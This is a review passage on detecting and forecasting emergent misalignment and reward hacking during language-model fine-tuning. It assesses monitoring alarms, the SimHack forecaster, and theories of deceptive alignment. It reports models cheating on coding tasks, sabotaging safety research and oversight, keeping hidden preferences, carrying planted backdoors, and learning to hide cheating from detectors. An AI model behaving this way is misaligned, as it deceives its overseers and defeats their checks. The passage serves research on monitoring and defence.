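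The gradient norm is easy to record, but its peak would make a poor alarm by itself. A developer can't recognise a peak until the gradient has started to shrink, and gradients also peak for other reasons. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, the gradient norm spiked each time the training data changed, including when it changed from risky answers to safe ones, so an alarm triggered by spikes would also have sounded just before the model became better aligned.

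*Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes hallucination, the invention of facts, as an earlier sign of misalignment. Park, Chauhan and Liu fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on medical and mathematical data, each in a clean, a mildly bad and a strongly bad version, and tested it every two steps. In the two bad medical runs, hallucination began rising at step 2 and malicious behaviour at steps 14 to 16. The abstract describes misalignment as evolving gradually, but the malice scores in these two runs had reached 31 and 47 out of 100 by step 20.

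Park and colleagues report that hallucination rose 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, before malice, but their onset dates imply a lead of only 12 to 14 steps. In the mathematical runs, hallucination scores rose above 60 while malice stayed below 1, so an alarm based on hallucination would have correctly predicted malice in the medical runs but been false in the mathematical ones. Fine-tuning on bad medical answers also directly teaches a model to state falsehoods, so the early rise in hallucination may mainly show that the model is learning its task. Park and colleagues did not test whether stopping at the alarm would have prevented the malicious behaviour.

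The toxic persona feature gives a different kind of warning, one based on the share of bad data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on each of several mixtures of good and bad answers. The feature became noticeably more active when 5 per cent of the data were bad, while misaligned answers appeared only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. This would help a developer who was adding data of uncertain quality in stages, but it wouldn't tell a developer in the middle of one run when the behaviour was going to change.

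At 5 per cent bad data, the feature indicated misalignment in models that passed the misalignment test. This could have been a false alarm, or the test could have been too weak. The test did miss misalignment in one case, a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. The feature was also more active in this model, which scored zero for misalignment on the main test but showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

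Wang and colleagues identified the toxic persona feature using models they already knew were misaligned. They then ranked 2.1 million features by how much each one's activity rose on the fine-tuning data, without using the misalignment test, and the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. A researcher with no particular misbehaviour in mind might therefore have found it, but would have had to work out which of the 100 mattered.

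Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested an alarm on data they had not used to build it. They first record a model's average internal activity under instructions that express a trait, such as honesty or power-seeking, and under instructions that contradict it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction for that trait. At each checkpoint, they give the model 115 neutral prompts and measure how far its average activity has moved along seven such directions. A statistical model then estimates the share of misaligned answers, and the alarm sounds when the estimate exceeds 6 per cent.

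They calibrated the alarm on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. It missed 1.8 per cent of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms at 2.0 per cent of the 251 safe ones. It missed 44 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints when seven random directions replaced the traits. An alarm based on the training loss missed 47 per cent. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' findings, because the loss can track misalignment within one model and dataset but still be useless for comparing different ones.

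The alarm detects misalignment well but rarely forecasts it. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it sounded before the change in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. An alarm that sounds before the behaviour changes counts as false at that checkpoint, and all five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous. The alarm never sounded in the 12 runs that stayed safe. That is encouraging, but with only 12 runs the true false-alarm rate per run could still be as high as 22 per cent, and all 12 used the same kind of data, sequences of numbers.

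Nghiem and colleagues used a fourth dataset to test whether the alarm responds to fine-tuning of any kind. They trained models on dangerous and on harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In one model, the harmless answers moved the internal activity 72 per cent as far as the dangerous ones did, yet false alarms across all four models stayed below 1 per cent. The alarm worked less well when the model or the training method changed.

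| Where the alarm was used | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| New datasets, same models and method | 1.8% |
| Extreme sports | 6.2% |
| Training all the weights instead of using LoRA | 22% |
| A Qwen model with 14 billion weights, not recalibrated | 100% |
| The same Qwen model, recalibrated | 16% |

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict misalignment from measurements made before fine-tuning. A model's internal activity on a question explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how well aligned its answers were after fine-tuning. This helps to predict which questions will get misaligned answers, but not when during training the misalignment will appear. They also derived the prediction rule from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so a developer couldn't have used it before fine-tuning.

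### Learning to cheat in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule instead of doing the task. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat on the coding tasks used to train it. Other misbehaviour, including sabotage of safety research, rose sharply at about the same time, so cheating was a sign of the wider change but gave little warning of it. It was also an unreliable sign. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved much less in other ways.

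Researchers need to define the onset of reward hacking before they can forecast it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires two signs together: a gap between the reward used in training and a cleaner one, and a large share of shortcuts among the high-scoring answers. It applies twelve pairs of thresholds to these signs, each giving a date, and takes the most common date as the onset. Shortcuts involving tone and word choice tended to appear early and self-praise later, so the onset of one kind of hacking does not reliably predict the onset of another.

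In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast, before a training run begins, when the model will start to cheat. They trained Qwen3 models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In one version, the prompt mentions a function that will test the solution but doesn't show the function's code, so a model can earn the full reward by writing its own, easier test. They define the onset of cheating as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers exploit the loophole.

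Their simulator doesn't represent the model's weights. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that an answer is correct, cheats or fails in some other way. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of answers from these probabilities, works out which ones the reward would favour and adjusts the probabilities. Leaving out a smoothing term, the rule is

Δ → (1 + *η*A)Δ + *η*b

Here Δ is the change since training began in the log-odds of cheating, or of a correct answer, relative to an ordinary failure, and *η* is the learning rate. Both A and b depend on the answers drawn, and Deng and colleagues fit this dependence to real training runs. While A strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, b lets success on one problem affect behaviour on others.

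Log-odds help explain why the initial rate of cheating is a poor predictor of when the onset will come. On a problem that a model otherwise always fails, going from 0.1 per cent cheating to 50 per cent requires a rise of 6.9 in the log-odds. Starting from 1 per cent requires a rise of 4.6, so ten times as much initial cheating reduces the required rise by only a third. A difference in the speed of learning can easily outweigh that reduction, and Deng and colleagues found that a model with more initial cheating could take longer to reach the onset.

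The number of answers per problem matters because training can't reward a cheat that never occurs. If one answer in a thousand cheats, the chance that a batch contains a cheat is 1.6 per cent with 16 answers and 6.2 per cent with 64. Cheating then spreads because each success makes the next more likely, so critical slowing down would give no warning here either.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights. They then used it to forecast the onset for a model with 4 billion weights under eight training recipes that they had not used to fit the simulator. They compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each recipe. As a baseline, they used five of the real runs to predict the other five.

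| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11% | 24% |
| Correlation between predicted and actual ranking of recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Penalty for forecasts of early onsets (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

This baseline is much stronger than those most alarms have been tested against, but splitting the runs into two groups of five puts it at a disadvantage. If the slower runs fall in one group, the other must contain the faster ones. For averages, this makes the error exactly twice that of a forecast equal to the average of all ten runs, and medians should behave similarly. Such a forecast would have had an error of about 12 per cent. SimHack therefore did about as well as someone who already knew the typical onset for each recipe, which is impressive for a forecast made without training the larger model. Its advantage over the baseline nearly disappears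 in the last row, which gives the result that matters most to a developer trying to avoid cheating: the error in forecasting the step by which one run in five will have reached the onset.

Deng and colleagues also used the forecasts to try to delay cheating. They designed several orders for presenting the problems, chose four using the simulator, and then trained real models on them. Cheating began 97 per cent later on average than with four more ordinary orders. Presenting easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier cheating than many of the alternatives. Training models on some of the rejected orders as well would show how much of the delay came from the simulator's selection and how much from the researchers' designs.

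SimHack needs reference runs on the same pool of problems and a detector for the cheating. It can't forecast the discovery of a loophole nobody has noticed, or whether cheating will lead to wider misalignment. Runs in which cheating never became dominant count as having their onset at the last step, so the error in the table reflects how well SimHack predicts when cheating will take over more than how well it predicts whether it will.

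### Theories of abrupt changes in goals

SimHack's variables are counts of answers, which anyone with the same detector can check. Theories of sudden changes in a model's values tend to use variables that are harder to check.

Truong proposes that neural network training and the chemistry that preceded life belong to one class of systems, governed by the rate of entropy production and by −ln *p*\*, where *p*\* is the long-run probability of finding the system in a given state. Truong adds a feedback of strength κ, through which a system's internal model of itself influences what it does next. On this account, sudden changes in alignment occur when κ passes a critical value.

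For a language model, a state is a setting of all its weights. The long-run probability *p*\* describes training that has continued until the distribution of weights stops changing, but fine-tuning usually ends long before that. Nobody can estimate a probability distribution over billions of weights from a few runs. Developers also can't set κ directly. Truong assumes that the rank of a LoRA addition controls κ, and sets κ's critical value using cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.1, taken from research on whether models can report their own internal states. Like tension and alienation in the Gartree study, κ depends on choices that another researcher could reasonably make differently.

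Truong does say what would count against the theory, which many of Zeeman's models of behaviour failed to do. One prediction concerns the delay between the peak in the gradient norm and the change in behaviour:

delay ∝ (1/κ) × ln N

where N is the number of basic representations the network uses. The prediction fails if the delay doesn't depend on the rank of the LoRA addition. Truong presents the formula as a conjecture, by analogy with a law for grokking. Since the constant of proportionality is unknown, the formula can't give a date until someone has measured the delay in an earlier run. Truong also predicts that the density-matrix alarm will peak when κ reaches its critical value, and that the effects of corrective training will start to last for a noticeably different time at that point.

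Another prediction is more precise but hard to test. The share of corrupted data needed to defeat a system's detection of real changes should be proportional to 1/(ln N)^γ, with γ between 0.85 and 1.15. Truong suggests training networks on modular arithmetic with wrap-round numbers from 53 to 1,009. If N were the wrap-round number and γ were 1, the share at 1,009 would be 57 per cent of the share at 53. It would be 62 per cent if γ were 0.85 and 53 per cent if γ were 1.15, so an experimenter would have to measure the share to within a few per cent.

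The existing evidence on corrupted data fits the theory poorly. Truong cites an experiment in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models trained on far more data, so the poisoned share fell much faster than a logarithm would suggest. Truong treats this mismatch as information about how quickly N grows with model size. But if N can grow at whatever rate fits the data, almost any decline would be consistent with the theory, so a test would have to measure N independently.

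A model posted on an internet forum gives an actual number for a change in values. It concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its trainers wish while keeping preferences that conflict with theirs. The model borrows an equation that describes how a substance or a population spreads through space:

∂v/∂t = D∇²v + λv(1 − v) + γ(v_target − v_surface)

Here v is the degree to which the network has taken on the intended values, D is how readily those values spread between its features, λ is how fast they grow, and γ is the pressure from training. In simulations of this equation, hidden preferences survive when γ is below about 1.8 and collapse above that, although the accompanying figure gives the critical value as 1.64.

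A developer can't use either number to set anything. Calculating ∇²v requires a map of which features of a network are neighbours, and the post assumes that values spread evenly across it. The units are also arbitrary. Since γ is a rate, measuring time in units twice as long would change the threshold from 1.8 to 3.6, and the model doesn't specify how many training steps make up one unit. The reported average error of about 5 per cent comes from 200 simulated runs, with no data from a real network. The post proposes an eight-week test on real checkpoints, but it would first need a way to measure v.

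### Monitoring without a good theory

Developers can monitor a model without knowing why its behaviour changes. They also have an advantage over lake managers, because they can restore an earlier state. If an alarm sounds at the checkpoint where misalignment first appears, the developer can discard that checkpoint and return to an earlier one, as the developers of K2-Horizon did after loss spikes. The alarm does not need to sound in advance, provided that the model has not yet acted outside its training environment. Nghiem and colleagues' alarm is therefore useful even though it almost never gives advance warning, because it had sounded by the first dangerous checkpoint in 20 of the 24 dangerous runs.

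The measurement also takes less computing than generating and grading answers at every checkpoint. Developers can therefore use it to choose which checkpoints to test fully, as long as they also fully test some where it raises no alarm. In Nghiem and colleagues' test, 46 per cent of the checkpoints were dangerous and 98 per cent of the alarms were correct. If only 2 per cent of checkpoints were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, about half of the alarms would be false, but each false alarm would lead only to an extra test.

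Deng and colleagues warn that adding a cheating detector to the reward can teach a model to hide its cheating. Developers can avoid rewarding concealment by using the detector only to decide when to stop training, which checkpoint to keep or which training problems to repair. SimHack can help with repairs because the fitted b shows which problems are most likely to spread cheating to others. The three highest-ranked problems had all produced hard-coded answers or other shortcuts, even though such answers were not the most common kind of failure.
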